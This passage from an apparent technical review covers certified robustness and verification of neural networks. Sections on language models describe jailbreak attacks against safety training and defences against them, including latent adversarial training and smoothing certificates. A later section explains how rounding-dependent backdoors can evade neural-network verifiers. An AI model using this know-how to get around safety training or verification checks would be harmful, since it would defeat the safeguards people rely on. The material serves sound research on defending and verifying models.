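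The coverage figures overstate verified coverage because they include regions that the verifier could not prove. The new variants also come from the same original sentences as the boxes, and largely from the same rules, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a new user's question would fall inside a box.

For the comparison of training methods, the following figures are the percentages of regions that the complete verifier Marabou could prove. The last column uses word-level variants for R-U-A-Robot and paraphrases for the medical data:

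| Dataset | Training | Balls, ε = 0.05 | Boxes, character variants | Boxes, word variants or paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Ordinary | 1.79 | 4.88 | 11.69 |
| | Augmentation, character variants | 0.72 | 8.49 | 13.90 |
| | PGD in balls | 18.46 | 21.99 | 41.93 |
| | PGD in character boxes | 7.37 | 30.41 | 41.93 |
| | PGD in word boxes | 12.17 | 25.82 | 45.12 |
| Medical | Ordinary | 37.96 | 64.03 | 61.57 |
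| | Augmentation, character variants | 1.14 | 37.05 | 49.65 |
| | PGD in balls | 62.57 | 79.32 | 66.22 |
| | PGD in character boxes | 51.70 | 77.59 | 76.58 |
| | PGD in paraphrase boxes | 57.45 | 81.94 | 82.24 |

PGD training helped in every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Casadio and colleagues conclude that augmentation makes networks harder to verify. The results on the medical data support this, but on R-U-A-Robot, augmentation with character variants raised Marabou's success rate on both kinds of box.

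They also conclude that training on boxes of similar meaning generally beats training on balls. The Marabou results mostly support this, but on the medical data ERAN verified slightly more of the paraphrase boxes for the network trained on balls (59.76%) than for the network trained on those boxes (57.36%). The choice of verifier can matter more than the choice of region. For the network trained on the paraphrase boxes, Marabou verified 82.24% of the same boxes and α,β-CROWN verified 88.41%.

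Casadio and colleagues also took paraphrases from Vicuna, discarded those whose vectors were too far from the original's, and counted coverage only over verified regions. Robust training raised coverage from 58.8% to 70.6% on the medical data and from 2.9% to 21.7% on R-U-A-Robot. Larger embedding models made verification harder. With a 2.7-billion-parameter model instead of the 22-million-parameter one, and without the filter, Marabou verified 24.9% of the medical regions, down from 70.6%.

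Paraphrases with the wrong meaning are probably more common than a count based on the original labels suggests. By that count, at most 3 of the 3,400 R-U-A-Robot regions contained a variant of a sentence from the opposite class, and none of the medical regions did. But the count misses any paraphrase that changes the meaning of a sentence from the right class, because the paraphrase keeps the original label. When two people reviewed 50 of Vicuna's R-U-A-Robot paraphrases, they judged the label still correct for only 78% and 70% of them. They often disagreed about which ones, so the true rate is uncertain.

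### Interval bounds over long contexts

Interval bounds widen with depth, and Casadio and colleagues cite evidence that IBP cannot certify useful robustness on networks with more than about ten layers. Long texts create a similar difficulty. A recurrent network reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a state of fixed size, so it applies the same update 500 times to read a 500-token review. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* shows when errors in the bounds build up over these updates.

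In Mamba, a recent recurrent design, each number h in the state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$$

where a lies between 0 and 1 and u depends on the current text. Suppose a is always 0.9 and u is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction. The radius of the interval for h then changes from r to 0.9r + 0.1 at each step, and it settles at 1 however long the text is. The intervals for a and u may be loose, but repeating the update adds no further looseness.

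Other designs rotate pairs of numbers in the state. In one example, each step turns a pair by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. Each output is the sum or difference of the two inputs after both are multiplied by 0.6. IBP adds the two 0.6 factors regardless of sign, so its intervals grow by 20% per step while the real state shrinks. After 100 tokens, they are about 80 million times wider. The intervals form a box around each pair, and replacing the box with a disk solves the problem because a disk stays the same size when it turns.

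The same contrast appeared in two trained models of this kind, tested with perturbations of only 10⁻⁸, far too small to represent a real attack. Disks certified 89% and 93.5% of the documents even for an infinitely long context. From 1,024 tokens on, the box bounds for almost every document were too large for the computer to store. For LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs, boxes could certify nothing about a change 128 or more tokens before the end.

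Long contexts also expose a weakness in the IBP training loss. In Mamba and a simpler design called minGRU, the factor 1 − a scales whatever each token adds to the state. If q is the radius that the interval eventually reaches, its radius after n tokens is

$$r_n = q\,(1 - a^n)$$

With a = 0.9999, the radius reaches only 5% of q over a 512-token training text, but almost all of q over a long enough text. The bound for 512 tokens is sound, but it does not apply to 5,000 tokens. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving a closer to 1, without making the network any more robust over long contexts.

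The remedy is to compute the training bound for every possible number of repetitions of a passage. A minGRU-type model trained this way, with a limit on how slowly its state may forget, reached 83.7% clean accuracy on film reviews. It was certified against synonym substitutions on 72.2% of reviews with any number of copies of a fixed passage in front of the review, and on 75.0% without the passage. Mamba did less well, and two of its three training runs ended below 78% clean accuracy.

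These models have two layers, each 64 numbers wide. Their certificates do not cover inserted or deleted words, and no reviews were certified when the context could be any sequence drawn from a set of eight tokens. A drawback of the limit on forgetting is that the models retained no detectable trace of the review after 4,096 neutral tokens.

### Adversarial training inside a language model

For large language models, researchers have mostly adapted adversarial training. PGD cannot take a small step from one word to another, so it perturbs either the embeddings or, in latent adversarial training, the activations deeper in the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares the two approaches on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and applies the latent perturbations at its fourth layer. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality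 Traits* (2026) explains that latent adversarial training is appealing because deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so robustness there may last better than robustness to particular wordings.

The training data pair a harmful request x with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. If f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g the part after it, the version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) solves

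$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < 6} \; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

The inner search runs 16 steps of PGD to find a shift δ that makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts the model to give the harmless answer despite the shift. To reduce computation, it updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) similarly aims to reduce computation for both the attack and the defence.

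This resembles TAPS, but TAPS searches a box that contains every activation an allowed input can produce. The ball of radius 6 is not guaranteed to do this. A harmful prompt may produce activations outside the ball, and the ball may also contain activations that no prompt produces. Even a perfect search of the ball would therefore prove nothing about a defined set of prompts.

Two other methods choose the perturbations differently. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses the distances between paraphrases in embedding space to train for robustness to rewording, much as Casadio and colleagues did with their boxes. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains with random shifts to hidden layers, then blends the trained weights with the original ones to preserve the model's general abilities. Random shifts have the same weakness as random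 noise on images.

As with images, the benefit depends on the attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adversarial training works against the kinds of attack used in training, and that regularisers usually need less computation but may protect less well against targeted attacks.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and measured how many of 50 harmful requests three open models still refused. With defences that don't use randomness, such as filters and protective prompts, the models refused 0% of the requests in every case but one, where the figure was 2%. Most real attackers would know less, so such defences may still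 be useful in practice. The study did not test latent adversarial training.

### Certificates for large models

Defences that randomly alter the prompt did much better in the same test, with refusal rates of 62 to 88%. Chen and colleagues warn against trusting these figures, because randomness can make an attack's search fail even when adversarial prompts exist. They therefore used randomised smoothing to compute a lower limit on the robustness of safety detectors, which only label a request as harmful or safe. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the prompt. For one based on Llama-3-8B, it covered an average of 6.41 substitutions within a padded section at the end. The attacks could use 20 tokens there, so the certificate leaves a wide range of prompts undecided.

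*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with training. The method keeps the fixed parts of a prompt, randomly removes pieces of the rest, and fine-tunes the model to cope with the missing text. On Llama-3, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured by running those attacks and is not a certified rate.

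Some certificates also depend on assumptions about the attacker. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence based on random character changes, assumes that an adversarial prompt always fails once at least k characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because attack success falls gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that the attack fails with at least a given probability, which it estimates from known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but a new kind of attack could violate it.

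Without smoothing, language models can be verified only at much smaller sizes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies the next token predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, within a small neighbourhood of an input. It compares the predicted token directly with the others in the top 20 and uses a looser bound for the rest of the 50,257-token vocabulary. In one test, 25 of 50 samples passed the direct check but failed the looser bound. The neighbourhoods are continuous, so the embedding gap applies too. Memory is another obstacle, because standard tools must fit all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts α,β-CROWN to spread them over several.

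Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the growth of language models. They propose verifying a small classifier instead and placing it in front of the large model to send sensitive questions to a simple rule-based system. Such a classifier can also be more accurate at this task. On R-U-A-Robot, their ordinary classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93%, compared with 55% for Vicuna when they instructed it to recognise the questions. The certificate would guarantee only how the classifier labels questions inside the verified regions. It would not cover what the language model writes when a question gets past the classifier.

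## Why does a low training loss not prove robustness?

Every training method described so far makes some loss small. It is tempting to treat the final value as a proof, by the following argument:

1. The loss measures how badly the network violates robustness.
2. Training has made the loss very small.
3. Therefore the network is robust.

Adversarial, mixed and logical losses can all be small when the network is not robust. A sound verified loss does limit the violation, but the value a developer sees is usually an average over many inputs, and training has changed the weights since that value was computed.

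### When the attack misses the worst point

Minimising the adversarial loss does not guarantee a low value of the min-max objective, as Fan and Li (2020) note in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, because the attack may miss a worse point in the ball. Gowal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on a handwritten eight, running 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points at ε = 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight, but an exact solver found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

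*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that during catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training, accuracy against FGSM can jump as robustness disappears. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that accuracy against PGD falls to 0% even on the training images, so the collapse is not just a failure to generalise to new images.

Training with a multi-step attack reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some TRADES runs end with PGD accuracy far above AutoAttack accuracy. This happened more often with small batches, a high learning rate, many classes or a low weight β on the robustness term.

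### Gradient masking

The TRADES paper suspects gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Multiplying all the scores by a large number is enough to cause it. The two-neuron network from earlier has a margin of 0.2 at the input (1, 0.1), and with ε = 0.2 the ball contains an adversarial example. Multiplying its scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, so the adversarial example is still there. But the margin is now 200 and the loss is

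$$\ln(1 + e^{-200}) \approx 10^{-87}$$

If the loss at the clean input is too small for a 32-bit number, the computer stores both the loss and its gradient as zero. PGD that starts there never moves, so the adversarial loss is exactly zero even if the network is not robust at that input.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this problem in classifiers trained on voting data. Two of its networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, so the attack's gradients were zero. The effect was unintended, and changing the attack's loss function removed it.

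In other cases, the design of a defence causes the masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes and a way around each:

- The defence may include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step.
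- It may change each input at random, so that the gradient differs from run to run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- It may process the input many times over, so that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows enormous. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the gradient beat those with it, random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, an attack with no size limit sometimes fails, and a larger ε does not make attacks more successful. They warned that these signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat their absence as sufficient evidence that a defence does not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense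 of Security*, argue that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to masking.

### Defences that later attacks broke

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely, leaving between 0 and 9% accuracy, and the seventh partially. PGD training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

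Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had passed an adaptive evaluation. Most added no robustness. No single attack would have broken every defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample.

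Some of the thirteen defences added a new technique to adversarial training and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if the attack used in training does not reliably find adversarial examples, the network will not resist stronger attacks.

A later case shows how much the result can depend on the attack. "Ensemble everything everywhere" adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, improving their attack in stages:

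| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the predictions instead | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |
| The better of two tuned attacks on each image | 10.9% |

The defence was the same in every row. The evaluators also made a mistake. One of the defence's authors found a bug in the first version of their attack that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Such errors are easier to correct than missed attacks, because anyone can measure the perturbation in a saved adversarial example and run the network on it.

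Most of these defences failed because of how their designers tested them, not because of a training loss, but both cases involve the same mistake of treating an attack's failure as proof that no adversarial example exists. PGD training has held up much better, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues call adversarial training the notable exception among defences without proofs. This record is good evidence that much of its robustness is real. But as Athalye and colleagues put it, one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas "a defender must show no attack can succeed".

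### Penalties and constraints

Mixed and logical losses have the same weakness because they usually depend on an attack too. The MTL-IBP loss fell below ln 2 at an input where the two-neuron network had an adversarial example. Marabou could not prove the Lipschitz property for any image, even on networks trained for it. Wang, Eykholt and colleagues (2020) also note in *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* that training with DL2 cannot give provable guarantees.

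Even a perfectly measured penalty would not enforce a requirement, because training can accept some violation in exchange for a better fit to the data. Suppose a model has a single weight w, the data favour w = 1, and the requirement is that w must not be above 0. With a squared penalty, training minimises

$$(w - 1)^2 + \lambda \max(w, 0)^2$$

The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 99, the weight is 0.01 and the penalty term is only 0.0099, but the model still violates the requirement. No finite λ brings the violation to zero.

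Without the square, the penalty λ max(w, 0) enforces the requirement once λ reaches 2. That works here because the problem is simple enough to solve exactly. For a deep network, nobody knows in advance how large λ has to be, and training may stop well short of the minimum.

Fan and Li argue that a fixed weighted sum makes sense only when its terms do not compete, which is rare. Their method, AdvIBP, compares the gradients of the adversarial and IBP losses. If the gradients conflict, it prioritizes one loss and removes the part of its gradient that would increase the other. This avoids setting the weights by hand, but a verifier still failed to certify 66.57% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255.

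*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) instead imposes the requirement as a constraint. Its network keeps the inputs to its last layer within a range set by much simpler functions, so a solver can search the whole range for violations. When the solver finds one, the method looks for the smallest change to the last layer that fixes the violations found so far. Training makes one such repair after each update and a full series at the end.

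The requirement holds for every input it covers if the final search finds no violation, but there is no guarantee if the repairs reach their iteration limit first. The proof therefore comes from completing a search of the finished network, as a verifier does. SMLE handles requirements such as never predicting two incompatible labels together, but Francobaldi and Lombardi deliberately exclude perturbation balls around individual examples.

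### What a verified loss below ln 2 proves

The argument from a low loss is strongest when the loss comes from sound bounds and the weights are final. As before, let m̲ᵢ be a verifier's lower bound on the margin over wrong class i throughout the ball. If the verified loss at an input is below ln 2, then

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big) < \ln 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i} < 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \underline{m}_i > 0 \text{ for every } i$$

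The last step works because all the terms in the sum are positive, so each one must be below 1. This requires every m̲ᵢ to be positive, so the input has a certificate.

With more than two classes, an input can have a certificate even if its loss is above ln 2. With nine wrong classes and a lower bound of 1 on each margin, the loss is ln(1 + 9/e), or about 1.46, yet every margin is positive. Checking the margins directly is therefore better.

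Developers usually look at the mean loss instead. Suppose N inputs have a mean verified loss of L, and k of them have no certificate. Each of those k inputs has a loss of at least ln 2, and no loss is negative, so

$$k \ln 2 \le N L \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \frac{N L}{\ln 2}$$

For 50,000 inputs with a mean loss of 0.01, the total loss is 500, so up to 721 inputs (500/0.693, rounded down) may have no certificate. The mean does not identify which ones. It would have to be below about 0.000014 to guarantee that every input has a certificate.

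Real verified losses are much higher than 0.01. IBP failed to certify 8.21% of test images at ε = 0.3 for the network that Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST. By the same inequality, the network's mean verified loss over the full test set was at least 0.0821 × 0.693, or about 0.057.

The ln 2 threshold also applies only to the verified loss, but Gowal and colleagues ended training on an equal mix of clean and verified loss. With two classes, a clean loss of 0.2 and a verified loss of 1.0 average 0.6, which is below ln 2 even though the input has no certificate. The average guarantees a certificate by itself only if it is below half of ln 2, or about 0.35.

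### Why the loss logged during training is out of date

With 50,000 images in batches of 128, training updates the weights 391 times per epoch, so the mean loss logged for an epoch averages losses from 391 slightly different networks. Even the last batch's loss is computed before the final weight update. Small updates can matter, since Pan recorded robustness collapsing within 100 batches.

The logged bounds may also cover the wrong regions. During ramp-up, ε is below its target, so the bounds cover smaller balls than intended. If training randomly crops or flips the images, the bounds apply to balls around the altered copies rather than the original images.

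To get certificates, a developer has to freeze the weights, recompute the bounds around each original input at the intended ε, and check every margin. This amounts to running an incomplete verifier. With IBP it takes little computation, and a stronger verifier can then try the inputs that IBP leaves undecided.

### Differences between the verified and the deployed network

A correct certificate can still describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Most verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the network's output depends on the precision and order of the operations. For example, calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

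Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this difference to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just certified the network as robust around it, then used the verifier to find the most vulnerable point in the ball. Random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel around that point produced images that the network misclassified when run, although MIPVerify had ruled them out.

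An attacker who supplies the network can build a backdoor into it by hiding sums like the one above, so that their result switches the network's behaviour. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) did this to an MNIST network in *No Soundness in the Real World*. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had 0.11% accuracy when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor. All eight verifiers they tested missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of three that depended on the order of operations. The hardest one never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, but a different environment could trigger it.

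The danger appears much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates on three image classifiers, measuring perturbations by straight-line distance. At the usual radii, the search found none for ordinary test images. Specially constructed inputs did have false certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

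Murray then added a huge constant inside the MNIST network and subtracted its effect at the output. The two almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in practice they leave large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same manipulation produced 370 false certificates.

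Including the difference between the two networks in the proof fixes this problem. If every score of the deployed network stays within τ of the verified network's score throughout the ball, each margin can shrink by at most 2τ, so the certificate carries over if every m̲ᵢ is greater than 2τ. Murray's certifier computes a sound bound of this kind on rounding error. It certified almost as many inputs as before on every model except the CIFAR-10 one, where extra measurements recovered most of the lost certifications.

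Quantisation, which converts a network to low-precision integers to run faster, can cause much larger differences. If the smallest m̲ᵢ is 0.05 and quantisation can shift each score by 0.03, the gap between two scores can shrink by 0.06, so the certificate no longer applies. Henzinger and Rus (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, cite evidence that networks verified in floating point can become vulnerable after quantisation. They adapt IBP training to integer arithmetic and verify the quantised network itself. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), this is harder than verifying the idealised network.

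Converting a network to another file format can also change its behavior. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers usually check a copy of the network translated into the ONNX format, which has no precise mathematical definition of its operations. A proof about the copy applies to the original only if the translation is faithful.

### Does certified training give guarantees?

Certified training does not itself prove robustness, though many researchers describe it as if it did. Wang and colleagues write that, unlike defences with only empirical support, it "provides theoretical guarantees of a model's robustness". But they also report a certified error of 69.92% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP at ε = 8/255. The guarantee covered only about 30% of the test images, and training alone could not determine which ones.

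The usual wording has some justification. Certified training computes sound bounds at every step, and the final check can reuse the same code, so it is easy to see that check as part of training.

Training and verification are separate steps, and the verifier would return the same answer for identical weights found by chance. De Palma and colleagues obtained certificates for 61.97% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255 after training with IBP-R, whose loss is not a sound bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training makes such proofs much easier to obtain, but they have to come from the verifier.

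## What can be guaranteed about inputs nobody has checked?

According to *T4V*, by Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, methods that train on a robustness bound "do not provide guarantees on unseen data". Casadio and colleagues, in their study of text, write that verified regions do give guarantees over a large set of unseen inputs. Both are right, because they use "unseen" differently. In *T4V* it refers to inputs outside every region a verifier has checked, while Casadio and colleagues use it for inputs that lie inside a checked region but that nobody has run the network on.

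Near x₁ = 1, the two-neuron network from earlier has a margin of 2x₂, and a verifier can prove that it is robust at (1, 0.3) with ε = 0.2. The certificate covers every point in that ball, including infinitely many that nobody has tried, such as (0.93, 0.21). It does not cover (1, 0.05), because the ball stops at x₂ = 0.1. The network classifies this input correctly, with a margin of 0.1, but an attacker who lowers the second coordinate by 0.2 reaches (1, −0.15), where the margin is −0.3 and the answer is wrong.

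The certificate guarantees the network's answer at each point in the ball, but not its robustness there. The point (1, 0.12) is in the ball, so the network classifies it correctly, but an attacker starting there can change the answer by moving to (1, −0.08). For a point at distance d from the centre, the certificate guarantees robustness only within a radius of ε − d, which is 0.02 for this point.

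For images, the checked regions are tiny. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a ball with ε = 8/255 covers at most 16/255 of the range of each one. The ball therefore contains at most (16/255)^3072, or about 10^−3694, of all possible images. This figure exaggerates the problem because most of the remaining space is meaningless noise. But a new photograph will almost always differ from every test image by more than 8/255 in at least one number, which puts it outside all the checked balls.

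### Why local checks do not add up to a global guarantee

Suppose a verifier has certified a network on balls around 10,000 images, and z is an image outside all of them. Now add the following term to the score of one wrong class:

$$c \cdot \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{r}\sum_i |x_i - z_i|\Big)$$

The term equals c at z and drops to zero once the coordinates have changed by a total of r. A ReLU network can compute it, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). If c is large enough and r is small enough, the altered network gives the wrong answer at z but matches the original in every checked ball. All 10,000 robustness results hold for both networks, so they cannot guarantee the right answer at z. Such a guarantee requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how steeply the scores can change, or a statistical link between the checked inputs and the new ones.

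Checking more points will never establish local robustness everywhere, because no useful classifier has it. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that counterexamples must exist for any ε above zero. On a straight line from an input that the classifier labels "cat" to one that it labels "dog", the label must change somewhere, and two points on either side of the change can be as close together as you like. In the two-neuron network, the label changes at x₂ = 0.

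In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) let the network abstain. Their definition of global robustness requires that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, where abstaining does not count as a class. Their GloRo Nets answer only when a Lipschitz bound proves that the predicted class stays the same within a radius of ε/2. If two inputs within ε of each other both get an answer, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so both answers match the class predicted at that point and therefore match each other.

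This argument covers every input, tested or not. With ε = 0.2 and the exact Lipschitz constant of 2, the two-neuron network would answer only when the margin between its two scores is above 0.2. Near x₁ = 1, it would abstain whenever x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1, including at the vulnerable input (1, 0.05). However, the definition does not require correct answers, and a network that always abstained would meet it.

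### Checking each input as it arrives

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes certification after training, which measures performance on a labelled test set, from certification at deployment. In a deployed system, the verifier checks the ball of radius ε around each new input, and the system abstains if the check fails. Suppose an attacker changes an input x to x′, moving it by at most ε. The ball around x′ then contains x, so if the check succeeds, the network gives x′ the same answer it would have given x.

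When a network is deployed, a verifier can prove that its answer stays the same throughout a ball around an input, but not that the answer is correct. Proving correctness requires the correct class, which the developer knows for a test set but nobody knows for a new input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball.

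An attacker can also exploit the abstentions. In the two-neuron network, (1, 0.3) passes an exact check because its margin is 0.6 and can fall by at most 0.4. If an attacker moves the input to (1, 0.15), the answer stays the same, but the margin drops to 0.3, which is less than 0.4, so the system abstains. A system can avoid this only at inputs where the network is robust at twice the radius. The ε-ball around any point the attacker can reach then lies inside the larger ball.

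Speed is the main practical obstacle. Complete verifiers are too slow for most live systems. IBP is fast but works well only on networks trained to suit it. Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz bounds, which limit the network's slopes, because the developer can compute them once, before deployment.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Most networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit use straight-line distance. Their limit L means that moving the input by a distance d moves the whole list of scores by at most Ld. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·Ld, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If m(x) is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, the answer cannot change within the radius

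$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. Computing the radius takes one ordinary run of the network and works for any input.

To get L = 1, developers build the network from layers that never increase distances. ReLUs already have this property, so the difficult part is constraining the weights. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths. Brau and colleagues describe an early method that penalises weights for not being orthogonal, but this training makes them only approximately orthogonal, so the limit of 1 is also approximate.

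A stricter method computes the weights from unrestricted parameters θ, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). For a two-by-two matrix, the result is always a rotation. Training can change the angle, but no choice of θ makes the layer stretch anything.

Alternatively, the optimiser can update orthogonal weights in a way that keeps them orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its largest model had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a straight-line radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 35.0%. In *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, Lee, Lee and Park (2020) had reported 20.1%, which they believed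 was the first meaningful deterministic result on that benchmark.

These radii are not comparable with those in the IBP results. A straight-line radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or change every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image equally, by less than a tenth of a step each.

Architecture also limits what can be certified. Standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz bound. Some designs modify attention to give it one, but even among these, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

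Such a certificate is valid only if L is not too small. Many implementations use the power method to estimate how much a layer can stretch distances. This method approaches the true value from below, so it can make L too small. If the true value is 2 and the estimate is 1.9, the certified radius is about 5% too large. Brau and colleagues cite a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo Nets. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

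Methods that approach the true value from above avoid this error, but rounding still matters. To save time, Hu and colleagues approximate the orthogonal updates, restore exact orthogonality once per epoch, and train in 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that whether L is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify inputs for networks with no useful Lipschitz bound. It builds a new classifier from an existing network by running the network on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returning the class the network predicts most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise when changes to the input are measured by straight-line distance.

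Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that the network gives the most common class on a noisy copy. Let Φ⁻¹ be the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. However erratic the network is, moving the input by a distance d cannot lower Φ⁻¹(p) by more than d/σ. The averaging has, in effect, imposed a Lipschitz limit. The class keeps a majority as long as Φ⁻¹(p) stays above zero, so the answer is stable within the radius

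$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify, so clean accuracy tends to fall.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, since 0.993^1000 is about 0.001. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.23, and it rises to 1.91 if 100,000 copies all agree. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to ten in 10,000 could be false on average.

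All this sampling makes smoothing slow. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate it on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times for each input.

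The base network also has to work well on noisy images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Li and colleagues trained it on attacks against the smoothed classifier, which increased the certified radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and several earlier methods use a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

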